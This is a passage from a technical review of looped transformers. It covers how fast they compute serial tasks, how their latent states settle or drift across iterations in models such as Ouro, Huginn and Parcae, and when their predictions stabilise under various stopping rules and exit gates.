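S₅ was harder still. No network learned it under the standard curriculum of increasing lengths, and the smallest ones couldn't even multiply two elements after 40,000 training steps. S₅ has 14,400 pairs to learn, compared with 3,600 in A₅ and 576 in S₄. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on pairs alone for much longer before introducing longer sequences, all ten learned S₅. Since A₅ and S₅ belong to the same complexity class, the size of the multiplication table seems to matter more here than the problem's theoretical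 difficulty.

Retraining the same networks with a different training budget tests the speed law experimentally. Four A₅ networks with v = 1 learned to work under the tighter log₂ n + 3 schedule, and their speed rose to 2. Four S₄ networks retrained under a looser schedule slowed from 2.4 to 1.2.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the networks' serial process to weight sharing. They compared 12-layer networks with the same total number of parameters but different numbers of separate weight sets. On A₅, networks with three or more sets failed to learn the task. When the width was instead held constant, so that extra sets added parameters, networks with less sharing did slightly better on S₄. The failures may also depend on the training settings. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary 32-layer transformer never learned their task at the learning rate used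 for the looped networks, but learned it with four of five seeds at a lower rate.

### Prefix sums and walks through a graph

The pattern also appeared on the prefix-sum benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained four networks on 32-bit strings with n iterations. Two solved every 64-bit string and at least 96 percent of 128-bit strings, but no 256-bit or 512-bit strings. The other two failed at every length beyond 32, as did all the networks trained with log₂ n + 3 iterations.

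Bansal and colleagues' convolutional networks, by contrast, solved nearly all 512-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that local filters force the computation to move along the string and protect it from distant interference. The convolutional networks may also have followed a similar speed law. They were trained on 32-bit strings with up to 30 iterations, which required a speed of about 1.1 bits per iteration. With recall alone, accuracy on 512-bit strings peaked at iteration 466, which corresponds to the same speed. With the progressive loss, which also trains the network on shorter runs, it peaked at iteration 237, which corresponds to 2.2 bits per iteration. The comparison is rough because accuracy may not peak exactly when the network finishes.

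Sesodia and colleagues tested a different serial task, in which networks received the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and had to output the node a given number of hops from a starting node. On eight-hop questions, most networks with 8 or 16 iterations made about one hop per iteration, while networks with four iterations and a larger block made several hops per iteration. This agrees with the idea that the number of iterations available determines how much of the task a network does in each one.

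Their interventions only partly support a step-by-step account. When they copied in the state from a run that started elsewhere on the same ring, the network finished that run's walk. If the state stored only the current node, copying it from a run on a different ring should make the network continue from that node along its own ring. Only one of five networks did this more often than chance, and it did so in at most 19 percent of cases. One network with 16 iterations answered 99 percent of eight-hop questions correctly even though probes couldn't find hops 2 to 7 in its state.

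The speed can also vary within one network. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained a network to take eight steps through a graph in eight iterations. On some walks its readout advanced mainly one node per iteration, and on others mainly two. In a related network with six iterations, they froze the block and inserted a trained linear map before one extra iteration. One map made the block advance by one node in 99.6 percent of cases, and another made it advance by two in 98.2 percent. The same weights can therefore carry out different steps depending on the state they receive, so sharing weights does not guarantee a constant v, which is a property of particular trained networks.

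### Influence of training examples at each iteration

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* uses the training data to study iterations. It builds on TracIn, a method that estimates how much training on example z helped with example z′. TracIn takes the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients at several points during training, weights each dot product by the learning rate, and adds them up. A positive total means that training on z reduced the loss on z′.

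In a looped network, the gradient is a sum with one term per iteration, because every iteration uses the same weights. For example, the halving loop h → wh + ½, with w = ½, goes from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 in two iterations. The derivative of the last state with respect to w is 2.5, of which the first iteration's use of w contributes 1 and the second's contributes 1.5. Splitting the gradient of z′ this way divides the influence of z into one number per iteration, and these numbers add up exactly to the TracIn score.

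The paper applied the method to a network trained on parity with one iteration per bit. On the input 0101…, the influence rose and fell with a period of four iterations, and the state moved through a cycle of four clusters. A table that assigned an answer to each cluster predicted the correct parity on about 93 percent of random 40-bit inputs.

The paper interprets this as a small finite-state machine. The period probably comes from the input, since the running parity of 0101… is 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeats. A network that read one bit per iteration would therefore pass through four combinations of bit and parity. That rate is about what the speed law predicts for this training schedule. An input such as 001001… would test this explanation, because its running parity repeats every six bits.

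In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, the influence of mathematics problems grew almost exponentially over the iterations, and the last iteration usually contributed at least half, however many there were. The paper suggests that the model may count its iterations, but a settled state would produce the same pattern without a counter. At the halving loop's fixed point, the gradient is the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, and the first term, which comes from the last iteration, is half the total. Low influence at early iterations is therefore not evidence that they did little of the computation.

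### Eighty hops without eighty steps

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* shows how patching by position and iteration can reveal that the obvious interpretation of an accuracy result is wrong. The networks had to follow a chain of relations, such as the spouse of the performer of a song, through made-up facts learned in training. After training on chains of up to 40 relations, several networks were highly accurate on chains of 80, even when the block ran only four times per input in training. This accuracy suggested that each iteration followed many relations.

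The researchers then ran the network on a chain of 60 relations and replaced its state with the state from another chain, at one position and one iteration or layer at a time. Only replacements near the end of the chain had a large effect on the answer. The network had learned to guess the answer from the last few relations.

This shortcut worked because one relation could lead from several entities to the same entity. Each relation therefore lost some information about the starting entity, and after enough relations the start hardly mattered. Multiplying group elements doesn't lose this information, because every element has an inverse, so the first element affects every later product.

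The researchers rebuilt the dataset so that each relation was a permutation of the entities, which removed the shortcut. A network trained with eight iterations then learned chains of up to 16 relations, and with more iterations it reached 24.

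## Where the latent states of looped language models go

Nobody knows what the latent state of a looped language model should contain after a given iteration, and the same is true of HRM on Sudoku. But several looped language models have public weights, so researchers can run them for many more iterations than in training and track how the state changes.

Most of this work uses four families of models. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn from scratch on 800 billion tokens. ByteDance's Ouro learns how many iterations an input needs. Researchers made the retrofitted models by turning some layers of ordinary language models, such as Llama and OLMo-2, into a repeated block. Parcae limits how much of the old state each iteration can carry forward.

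| Model | Parameters | Layers before, in and after the block | Iterations in training | When the prompt enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | Once, as the starting state |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | Every iteration |
| Retrofitted Llama and OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Every iteration |
| Parcae | 0.14 to 0.77 billion | 2, 2, 2 to 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | Every iteration |

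The models with input injection start from random numbers, and the prompt reaches the block only through the injection. Ouro starts from the embedded prompt and never receives it again.

### Distance from iteration 128

Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, retrofitted Llama and the largest Parcae on 256 school-level mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with worked solutions. They recorded the state after every layer of every iteration and measured its distance from the same layer's state at iteration 128. The distance fell quickly and then stayed flat for the three models with injection, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

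Ouro's step size nevertheless fell to a low level. Its small steps kept adding up, just as steps of length 1, ½, ⅓ and so on keep shrinking while the total distance grows without limit. A test based only on shrinking steps could therefore count an Ouro model as settled.

Most of the drift also occurs after the four iterations used to train Ouro. The other 124 iterations show how the block behaves outside its training conditions, but they provide little evidence about what it computes in the first four.

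### A fixed point for every layer

A block of k layers applies B₁ to the state, then B₂, and so on up to B_k. Suppose the block as a whole leaves h* unchanged. The first layer turns h* into B₁(h*), the remaining layers turn that back into h*, and the first layer then produces B₁(h*) again. The state after the first layer is therefore the same at every iteration, and the same argument applies to every other layer.

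For example, suppose the first layer adds 3 to the state h and the second halves the result. Together they compute (h + 3)/2, whose fixed point is 3. At that fixed point, the state is 6 after the first layer and 3 after the second in every iteration. Blayney and colleagues found such a cycle in retrofitted Llama, whose state passed through the same sequence of points in every iteration.

A limit cycle takes more than one iteration to repeat, whereas the cycle through the layers takes exactly one. The flipping loop's state, for example, differs from one iteration to the next and returns after two. Someone who applied Knutson and colleagues' count of pieces and holes to the states after every layer could easily mistake a settled block of six layers for a six-point limit cycle.

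The example also shows that the layers of a settled block still change the state. The first layer adds 3 at every iteration, and the second undoes it.

### Why the attention patterns stop changing

An attention layer compares the states of the tokens to determine how much each token reads from the others. Because its weights never change, a settled state gives a settled pattern, as in Zhang and colleagues' proof. Blayney and colleagues prove a bound for states that are only nearly the same. Let X_t be the layer's input at iteration t and S(X_t) the attention pattern. Then

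‖S(X_t) − S(X_{t−1})‖ ≤ (Bκ/√d) ‖X_t − X_{t−1}‖

where B is the largest size the input can have, κ is the size of the product of the layer's query and key weights, and d is the width of the attention head.

The reason is easiest to see when the state is a single number x, so that the comparison is κx². Moving from x to y changes the comparison by κ|x + y||x − y|, which is at most 2Bκ|x − y| if |x| and |y| are at most B. The softmax function, which converts the comparisons into shares, at most halves this change. B is finite because these models normalise the input to every attention layer.

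The bound does not work in reverse, so similar attention patterns do not imply that the state is settling. Over eight iterations, Ouro's attention patterns were also very similar from one iteration to the next, although its state was not settling.

### Input injection and normalisation

Untrained networks settled only with injection, and those with Ouro's normalisation did not settle even then. Ouro normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward layer before adding it to the state. One possible reason the networks did not settle is that these updates cannot shrink as the state approaches a resting point. Adding injection to Ouro might therefore not be enough to stop its drift. Depth also mattered a little, as some 16-layer networks with injection and the pre-norm design oscillated.

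Blayney and colleagues explain the effect of injection by splitting the update into parts:

h_{t+1} = Ah_t + Be + R(h_t, e)

Here e is the embedded prompt, A carries the old state forward, B injects the prompt, and R contains everything nonlinear. Without injection, A is the identity, so the old state passes on in full and each update adds to it. The length of the state can therefore grow without limit. With injection, a learned matrix combines the state with e, and A is the half of that matrix that multiplies the state. If the entries of A are random with standard deviation σ, its spectral radius in a network of large width D is about σ√D. Xavier initialisation, a common choice, makes this about 0.82, so an untrained network loses some of its old state at every iteration.

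Training left the spectral radius of A below 1. It was 0.48 for retrofitted Llama, 0.45 for retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 for retrofitted OLMo-2. Huginn's was 0.24, but Blayney and colleagues caution that the equation doesn't hold for Huginn or Ouro, because both normalise the state itself. Huginn's spectral radius therefore doesn't explain why its state settles.

Even where the equation holds, A is only part of the update. The one-bit memory h → 1.5h − 0.5h³ has A = 1.5 if we treat the cubic term as R, but it still settles at 1 or −1 because the cubic term limits its growth. A spectral radius below 1 makes settling more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

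### Settling also depends on training

In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, the second part of the series, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models of Huginn's design, with injection, to run for exactly five iterations. Running them for 64 iterations raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25 percent when the gradient had passed through all five iterations in training, but by at most 2 percent when it had passed through only the last two. The large rise shows that injection alone does not make a trained model safe to run for more iterations than it was trained for, though a stable perplexity doesn't prove that the state has stopped changing.

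Ouro differs from the other three models in its injection, its normalisation, and its small, fixed number of training iterations. Any of these differences could matter, and comparing the four models cannot separate their effects.

The training schedule can also determine how large the steps are. Kolokolov's small models scale the update from each extra pass by a learned gate between 0 and 1. When training drew the number of passes from 1 to 6, the gates fell to between 0.1 and 0.5. When it drew from 2 to 4, they mostly stayed between 0.6 and 0.9, and the second pass turned the state much further. Kolokolov's explanation is that a model that must sometimes answer after one pass does most of the computation in that pass and leaves only small corrections for later. Small steps can therefore result from the schedule and needn't mean that the task requires gradual refinement.

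These models have no injection, but the direction of their state settled while its length kept growing. This resembles the illusion of convergence in Blayney and colleagues' untrained networks, but growth can't fully explain the settling. In the model trained with 2 to 4 passes, the length grew by 6 to 9 percent per pass, which would by itself reduce the angle between successive states by about as much, but the angle fell by about 20 percent per pass.

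A latent state can converge even when the model makes no use of recurrence. In Geiping and colleagues' second attempt to train Huginn, which failed, the block learned early on to ignore the state it received, and perplexity was the same after 1 iteration as after 32. A block that completely ignored its state would reach a fixed point in one iteration from any start, so it would pass every test of convergence and path independence.

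### The same stages in every iteration

In ordinary transformers, layers at different depths tend to do different work. Some layers, often early ones, mix information between tokens. The middle layers produce representations useful for tasks such as classification, and the last layers refine the next-token prediction. Researchers call these stages of inference.

Blayney and colleagues gave every layer a mixing score to find out whether a looped model spreads the stages over all its iterations or repeats them in each. The score is 0 if each token reads from only one token and 1 if each token reads equally from itself and all earlier tokens. In most of the models, the score rose and fell in much the same way within every iteration. The table compares this profile, including any layers before and after the block, with that of an ordinary transformer.

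| Looped model | Ordinary model | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one iteration | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

Retrofitted Llama has the highest correlation, but this is the least surprising result because it inherited its layers from Llama. Parcae is better evidence because it learned its stages from scratch. Training history can shape the pattern. Ouro 2.6B's developers made its 48-layer block by duplicating the smaller model's 24 layers partway through training, and each half of the block goes through the stages separately.

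In these models, then, an iteration looks more like a complete pass through an ordinary model than like one section of a much deeper one. Ouro has no separate output layers, so each iteration ends with a state close to a next-token prediction, and the first layers of the next iteration have to convert it back.

Unlike the other looped models, Huginn does not show the stages seen in ordinary models. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its repeated normalisation, which prevents the very large activations that produce those stages. When they set the output of the layer that creates these activations to zero in retrofitted Llama, the stages disappeared. This supports their explanation, though removing a layer's output can disrupt a model in other ways too.

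Some of the repetition is unavoidable, because once the state settles, each layer's attention pattern stops changing, and so does its mixing score. The resemblance to ordinary models is more informative, because the state could settle without it.

### Setting the stability by hand

Ouro differs from the other models in too many ways for a comparison to show what stability does. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained several versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae in which a single number ρ replaced the matrix A. They set ρ to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and trained each model with 8 iterations on average and never more than 16.

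A one-number version, h → ρh + 1, has a fixed point at 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1.33 for ρ = 0.25 and 4 for ρ = 0.75. With ρ = 1 there is no fixed point, and the state grows by 1 at every iteration.

The trained models behaved similarly. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran for more iterations than in training. The model's mixing scores also drifted from their values at iteration 16. With ρ = 0.25, the scores stayed close to their trained pattern up to iteration 128, and perplexity stayed level.

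This experiment is much better evidence than the comparison of finished models, because the architecture and training were otherwise the same. It shows that a carry of 1 causes trouble beyond the training range. But ρ also controls how much the model retains from earlier iterations, so the experiment changes more than stability. And if perplexity stays level, that shows only that the extra iterations did no harm. Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

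### Tokens settle at different depths

All these measurements average over tokens, which can behave very differently from one another. In one example from Geiping and colleagues, a user asked Huginn an unsafe question. The states settled slowly at the most important words of the question and at the start of the answer, and they settled at different rates at three identical dots in the text. Training did not require these differences, because it used the same number of iterations for every token in a sequence.

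Huang and colleagues define a token's convergence depth as the first iteration from which its relative step size stays below 2 percent for the rest of the run. Convergence depth describes the latent state, whereas the convergence time τ describes the decoded answer. In Huginn, convergence depth had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the token's position, and some later tokens settled before earlier ones.

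A token can meet the threshold while earlier tokens are still moving. Its state depends on theirs, so it cannot be exactly still, but the threshold allows some movement, and an earlier token has little effect on it if it attends to that token only weakly. A token that meets the threshold may also have much more movement left than its last step suggests. If each step is 0.9 times as long as the one before, a step of 2 percent can be followed by up to 18 percent more movement.

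The networks that multiplied group elements finished their positions from left to right at a constant speed. Huginn shows no such pattern across its text, but ordinary text doesn't require one, so this isn't evidence that Huginn would lack a serial procedure on a task that needed it.

Memory-saving methods test more directly whether earlier tokens have settled. The model processes each token using keys and values from earlier ones, which it normally stores separately for each iteration. If the earlier tokens have settled, the model can keep only the last set and use it at every iteration. Huang and colleagues cite results showing that this barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but makes Ouro's collapse at four iterations. The difference between the two models therefore also matters within Ouro's training range, about which the 128-iteration plot was weak evidence.

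### Orbits and sliders

The latent states of some tokens in Huginn don't seem to settle. Geiping and colleagues plotted the states along the six directions of greatest variation and found two unusual patterns. In an orbit, the state circles repeatedly, as it did for the token "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette. In a slider, it keeps moving in one direction. The same patterns appeared when the researchers restarted the model from different random states, which suggests path independence, although they judged this from the plots.

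They suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers, and that sliders might count iterations. They did not test either idea by changing the state. A probe could probably read the iteration number from a slider, but the model might not use that number, as with the sign in the flipping loop.

Blayney and colleagues counted these patterns across the GSM8K test set. Without a system prompt, only 0.02 percent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The share was 0.14 percent when the system prompt was the long persona description that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. Padding of the same length gave 0.05 percent, so length was not the only cause. Such tokens were even rarer in retrofitted Llama.

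Orbits are unusual, but the count misses small ones. Blayney and colleagues counted a token as settled if the cosine similarity with its final state was at least 0.95 in 90 percent of the iterations compared. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so a state could circle within that range forever and still count as settled. The limit cycles that Anil and colleagues found in maze networks would easily have met this criterion. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the percentages depend on them, although orbits were rare under every setting they tried.

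A token in an orbit goes through two cycles at once. Its state moves through the layers within each iteration, and the whole path shifts from one iteration to the next. Even in the largest orbit found, the stages of inference stayed nearly the same.

### Stopping when the steps become small

If a state settles, the model can save time by stopping once the step size falls below a threshold. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* argues that this rule can fail when the state follows a spiral, because the step size may level off while the direction of the steps keeps changing.

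The model in the paper has 12 layers, is the size of GPT-2, and loops three groups of layers separately. The paper describes successive steps as increasingly orthogonal over training, but the cosine between them settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, or angles of 50 to 60 degrees, so each step still continued partly in the direction of the previous one. Orthogonal steps would have a cosine of 0. The cosine is 1 in the halving loop, whose steps all point the same way, and −1 in the flipping loop.

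The proposed alternative uses the change between successive steps. With Δ_t = h_{t+1} − h_t, the model stops when

‖Δ_t − Δ_{t−1}‖ < threshold

holds twice in a row. As the threshold rose from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², this rule cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of quality. The step-size rule lost quality above 10⁻³. The Kullback–Leibler rule of Geiping and colleagues preserved quality but was slower.

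The new rule's advantage over the step-size rule may have less to do with spirals than the paper suggests. If two steps have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, the difference between them is as long as either step. At a cosine of 0.65, it is 0.84 times as long. The two rules therefore track almost the same quantity at the measured angles, and part of the improvement could come from requiring two small values in a row. The new rule would also stop a slider that was still moving at constant speed, because the difference between its steps is zero.

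Stopping Huginn early with the plain step-size rule barely changed its accuracy on GSM8K. Geiping and colleagues report 46.6 percent without early stopping and between 46.1 and 46.8 percent with a step-size threshold of 0.03. With their Kullback–Leibler rule, accuracy was between 44.4 and 45.9 percent. These figures don't include how many iterations each rule saved, so they don't establish which rule is better overall.

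Whether such a stopping rule is safe depends on how the model was trained. In Kolokolov's two-pass model, a strict threshold on the relative step size would never stop the run, while a rule based on direction would stop it after four or five passes, by which point the loss was already well above its best value. In the model trained with two to four passes, the direction also settled, but the loss stayed between 2.91 and 2.95 from the second pass to the eighth, so the choice of stopping point among those passes would have changed the loss by at most 0.04.

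## What looped language models predict at each iteration

The size of the steps shows only indirectly when a looped language model can stop, because users care whether the next token would still change. Olszowiec and colleagues checked this directly by reading out eight models' predictions after every iteration. They ran four versions of Ouro for six iterations, two more than in training, and Huginn for 16, half its training average. Two of the Ouro models are "Thinking" versions, which had extra training in written reasoning. The other three models were Parcae, LoopUS (which turns the ordinary model Qwen3 into a looped one), and a retrofitted OLMo-2.

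### Using the model's own output layers

Researchers often estimate what an ordinary transformer would predict halfway through by applying its output layer to the state of a middle layer, a method known as the logit lens. The output layer never received such states in training, so the result is only approximate. Looped models avoid this problem because every iteration ends at the point where the output layer is normally applied.

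The decoded tokens depend on both the layer and the decoding method. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, decoded Huginn's state after each of the four layers in its block while the model did simple arithmetic. When they passed the state after the fourth layer through the coda, as the model itself does, nearly all the top tokens were numbers or signs. The logit lens decoded the same state as words such as "friendships" and "unity". After the first layer, the logit lens produced numbers and the coda produced almost none.

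Reading a prediction at the right point shows what an early state contains only if training also covered the early iterations. Ouro's training covered them. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which trains a model with the 1.4B Ouro design, describes a loss that includes the prediction after each of the four iterations. Huginn's training used a random number of iterations, so its output layers were also trained on states of many depths. LoopUS is a doubtful case because its predictions after the first iteration are so poor that they may reveal little about what the state contains.

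The researchers could measure accuracy on prompt tokens because the true next token is known. For answer tokens, they could only check whether an early iteration's prediction matched the token the model produced after its last iteration, and that token may be wrong. For example, if a model answers 47 + 38 with 75 and its first iteration already predicts the 7, that token counts as decided at iteration 1, just as the 8 in the correct answer, 85, would.

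### Most answer tokens are decided at once

The table gives the share of answer tokens whose state settled, the share decided at the first iteration, and the accuracy on prompt tokens, all in percent.

| Model | Iterations run | State settles | Decided at iteration 1 | Accuracy at first iteration | At best iteration | At last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 10–19 | 80 | 53.4 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
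| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 6 | 40–62 | 76 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 46.3 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 93–96 | 89 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 6 | 86–92 | 85 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 45.2 |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8 | 100 | 88 | 36.8 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 16 | 100 | 88 | 43.7 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 100 | 33 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Huginn | 16 | 98–99 | 33 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 62.0 |

In six of the eight models, 76 to 89 percent of the predicted answer tokens did not change after the first iteration. In LoopUS, only 33 percent had settled by then, but 96 percent had settled one iteration later. Only Huginn's predictions settled gradually, taking 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations to reach 90 percent. Running Ouro for six iterations instead of four can't explain its high figures, since a token that stays the same through six iterations also stays the same through the first four.

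In the same six models, only 61 to 77 percent of predictions on prompt tokens were settled at the first iteration. A likely reason is that a model generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, while someone else wrote the prompt. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found a similar level on Wikipedia text, where Ouro 2.6B's first iteration matched its last on about 60 percent of tokens, and its third on 92 percent.

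The table also shows only a loose connection between whether a model's state settles and how often its predictions change. Ouro 1.4B's state rarely settled, yet 80 percent of its answer tokens never changed after the first iteration. Huginn's state settled for nearly every token, but its top prediction changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token over the iterations.

Problem difficulty had almost no effect on how often predictions changed or how many tokens settled. Between the easiest and hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, the number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 in every model, and the share of settled tokens differed by less than three percentage points. The one exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers in the problems grew from one digit to three.

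This is good evidence that the models do not spread extra effort over the whole solution of a hard problem. It is weaker evidence that difficulty doesn't matter, because a hard problem may need a longer solution in which most tokens are as easy as those in an easier problem. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, which requires the unstated step of identifying Italy. The words decoded inside Ouro's first iteration were all about footwear, and "Italy" appeared only in the second. This is one handpicked prompt, but it shows a delay that an average over thousands of tokens could easily hide.

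### Accuracy and calibration

Base Ouro predicted the prompt best after three or four iterations, which matches the number used in training. With two more iterations, Ouro 1.4B fell from 60.5 to 58.0 percent, while Ouro 2.6B lost almost nothing. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that Ouro has learned a four-step pipeline rather than a process that keeps improving. The smaller model's decline supports this, but the larger model's nearly constant results would fit either description.

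The Thinking versions were best at iteration 1 or 2 in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. In the smaller Thinking model, the later iterations corrected predictions for 7.0 percent of the tokens and introduced errors in 9.1 percent. The paper's claim that these models get worse with every iteration is too strong, because the smaller model was best at iteration 5 on two of the five datasets. Predicting the prompt is also a different skill from solving the problem in it, so training a model to write reasoning may make it worse at predicting how a question continues without making it worse at answering.

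LoopUS gained the most accuracy, 18 points, but almost all of that came from its second iteration. Huginn improved over many more iterations, from 45.4 to 62.0 percent, and made 95 percent of this gain by iteration 8 to 10. Its predictions changed from wrong to right on 19.1 percent of tokens and from right to wrong on 2.5 percent. Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2 gained two to four points in the first few iterations and then stayed level.

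The researchers also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted the tokens by confidence into 15 groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. A group with 90 percent confidence and 70 percent accuracy has a gap of 20 points. In Ouro 1.4B, the average gap fell from 18 points at the first iteration to a low of 6, then rose to 9 by the sixth. In the Thinking models, it grew from 13 or 14 points to between 18 and 21, so they became more overconfident as they became less accurate.

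For 3 to 11 percent of prompt tokens, some earlier iteration predicted the right token and the last one didn't. A model whose prediction changes between iterations will sometimes produce the right token by chance, so these cases don't show that the model had computed the answer and then lost it. A majority vote over the iterations was never more accurate than the best single iteration.

### Why Ouro seems both to settle and to drift

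Blayney and colleagues found that the state of the 1.4B Ouro model keeps drifting. Olszowiec and colleagues report a consistent result for that model, the only one both studies tested: its state settled for only 10 to 19 percent of tokens. In the 2.6B model, they report that the state settled for 93 to 96 percent of tokens.

The two groups also used different tests. Olszowiec and colleagues compared the average size of the last third of the steps with that of the first third. Ouro's six iterations have five steps between them, and a third of five rounds down to one, so for Ouro the test compared the step from iteration 5 to 6 with the step from 1 to 2. Blayney and colleagues measured the distance to the state at iteration 128.

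A state can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose its first step has length 1 and its later steps level off at 0.1, all in the same direction. At iteration 6 the ratio is 0.1, below the limit of 0.25, so the token counts as settled. But the state still moves 12.2 over the next 122 iterations. Ouro 2.6B might therefore drift too, and running it for 128 iterations would show whether it does.

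The choice of 0.25 matters little for most of the models, whose last steps were 3 to 15 percent as long as their first, but it matters for Ouro 1.4B Thinking, where the figure was 28 to 30 percent. Ouro's ratio also depends on a step beyond the training range, so neither test shows clearly what happens during the four iterations the model normally runs.

### Are the later iterations idle?

Even if most tokens are decided at the first iteration, this test does not show that the later iterations are wasted, because every token followed text that the model had written with all its iterations. A model that stopped after one iteration would have to continue from its own earlier mistakes. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that they did not test this.

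An average over tokens also weights every token equally, but a single wrong digit can spoil everything that follows. Even in Ouro 2.6B, about 11% of tokens were still unsettled after the first iteration, and these may well include the ones on which the solution depends.

Attention patterns suggest that some important work happens in later iterations. One test used prompts that stated the answer to a question and measured how much attention the prompt's last token paid to that answer in the last layer of the block. At the first iteration, no model paid the answer more attention than it would get from an even spread. In Ouro 1.4B, this attention then grew sixteenfold within two iterations, to about twice the even level. Huginn reached the same level more slowly. Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2 stayed at the even level throughout, so not every looped model shows this growth, at least in that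 layer.

Multiple-choice questions are a better test because a single choice decides whether the answer is right. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, gave Huginn 128 questions from each of two benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and compared its choice at each iteration with its choice at iteration 32. The table shows how these choices differed.

| Benchmark | Iteration | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer | Change in accuracy, points |
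|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | +13.3 |
| MMLU | 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | +4.7 |
| MMLU | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | −1.6 |
| MMLU | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.8 |
| ARC | 4 | 23 | 27 | 51 | −3.1 |
| ARC | 8 | 21 | 12 | 44 | +7.0 |
| ARC | 16 | 9 | 10 | 10 | −0.8 |
| ARC | 24 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.0 |

Of Huginn's 128 MMLU answers, 56 changed after the eighth iteration. By then, the model had already settled most of the tokens in ordinary answers, so the most important choices can settle much later than the average token. Accuracy on MMLU clearly improved after the fourth iteration. After the sixteenth, answers on both benchmarks kept changing, but about as many became wrong as became right.

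The ARC rows show why agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. From iteration 4 onwards, 101 of the 128 answers changed, but accuracy did not improve. Huginn's choices became stable, but only 27 of its final answers were correct. That is 21 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Part of the problem was the format, which required the model to name the letter of an option. When Luo and Yu scored the full text of each option on a separate set of 32 ARC questions, Huginn reached 49 percent.

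A model's scores can keep changing without affecting its choice. Suppose three options have scores of 3, 1 and 0. All three could rise together to 5, 3 and 2, the leader could pull ahead to give 6, 1 and 0, or the last option could partly catch up to give 3, 1 and 2. In each case some score moves by at least as much as the original lead, but the first option still wins. A test that considers only the size of the remaining changes therefore detects later than necessary that the answer is settled. Accounting for which options gained, and how far behind they were, identified that point earlier by 22 to 34 percent of the total iterations. The calculation needs the scores from the finished run, so it can't be used to decide when to stop a model.

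Networks can also reach an answer early because the training loss rewards early answers. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* with small networks that evaluated expressions with up to ten arithmetic operations modulo 23. Every network ran for up to six iterations, and the training loss was a weighted average of the losses after each iteration. With equal weights, the networks needed 4.5 iterations on average to reach 95 percent accuracy. When the first iteration had a weight of 0.3 and later ones had progressively less, they needed 2.5. The architecture and task were the same, so the iteration at which an answer appears depends partly on the loss and does not measure how many steps the problem needs.

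A prediction can also stay the same while the model works on something it will output later. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* asked Ouro which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, and counted how many combinations of layer and token position contained certain concepts. "Euro", a plausible wrong answer, peaked at 259 combinations in the second iteration and then fell to 188. "Italy" rose at every iteration, from 177 to 390, and Ouro correctly answered "lira". Huginn answered "euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared in its state. The comparison involves a single question and no intervention, so it cannot show that the growing signal for "Italy" produced the right answer.

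### Learned exit gates

Ouro has its own mechanism for deciding when to stop. After each iteration, a small learned layer called the exit gate gives a halting probability e_t, the probability of stopping now if the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping exactly at iteration t is therefore

q_t = e_t (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_{t−1})

and the last iteration receives whatever probability remains. The model stops once the sum of the q_t so far reaches a chosen threshold.

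According to Olszowiec and colleagues, Ouro's gates fire 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the token is decided, and LoopUS's gate fires 16.6 iterations after. (The table's caption gives 3.2 to 4.1 as the iteration at which Ouro's gates fire, but the columns show that it is the delay.) Much of Ouro's delay could come from how the researchers measured it, so its gates may be less wasteful than they look.

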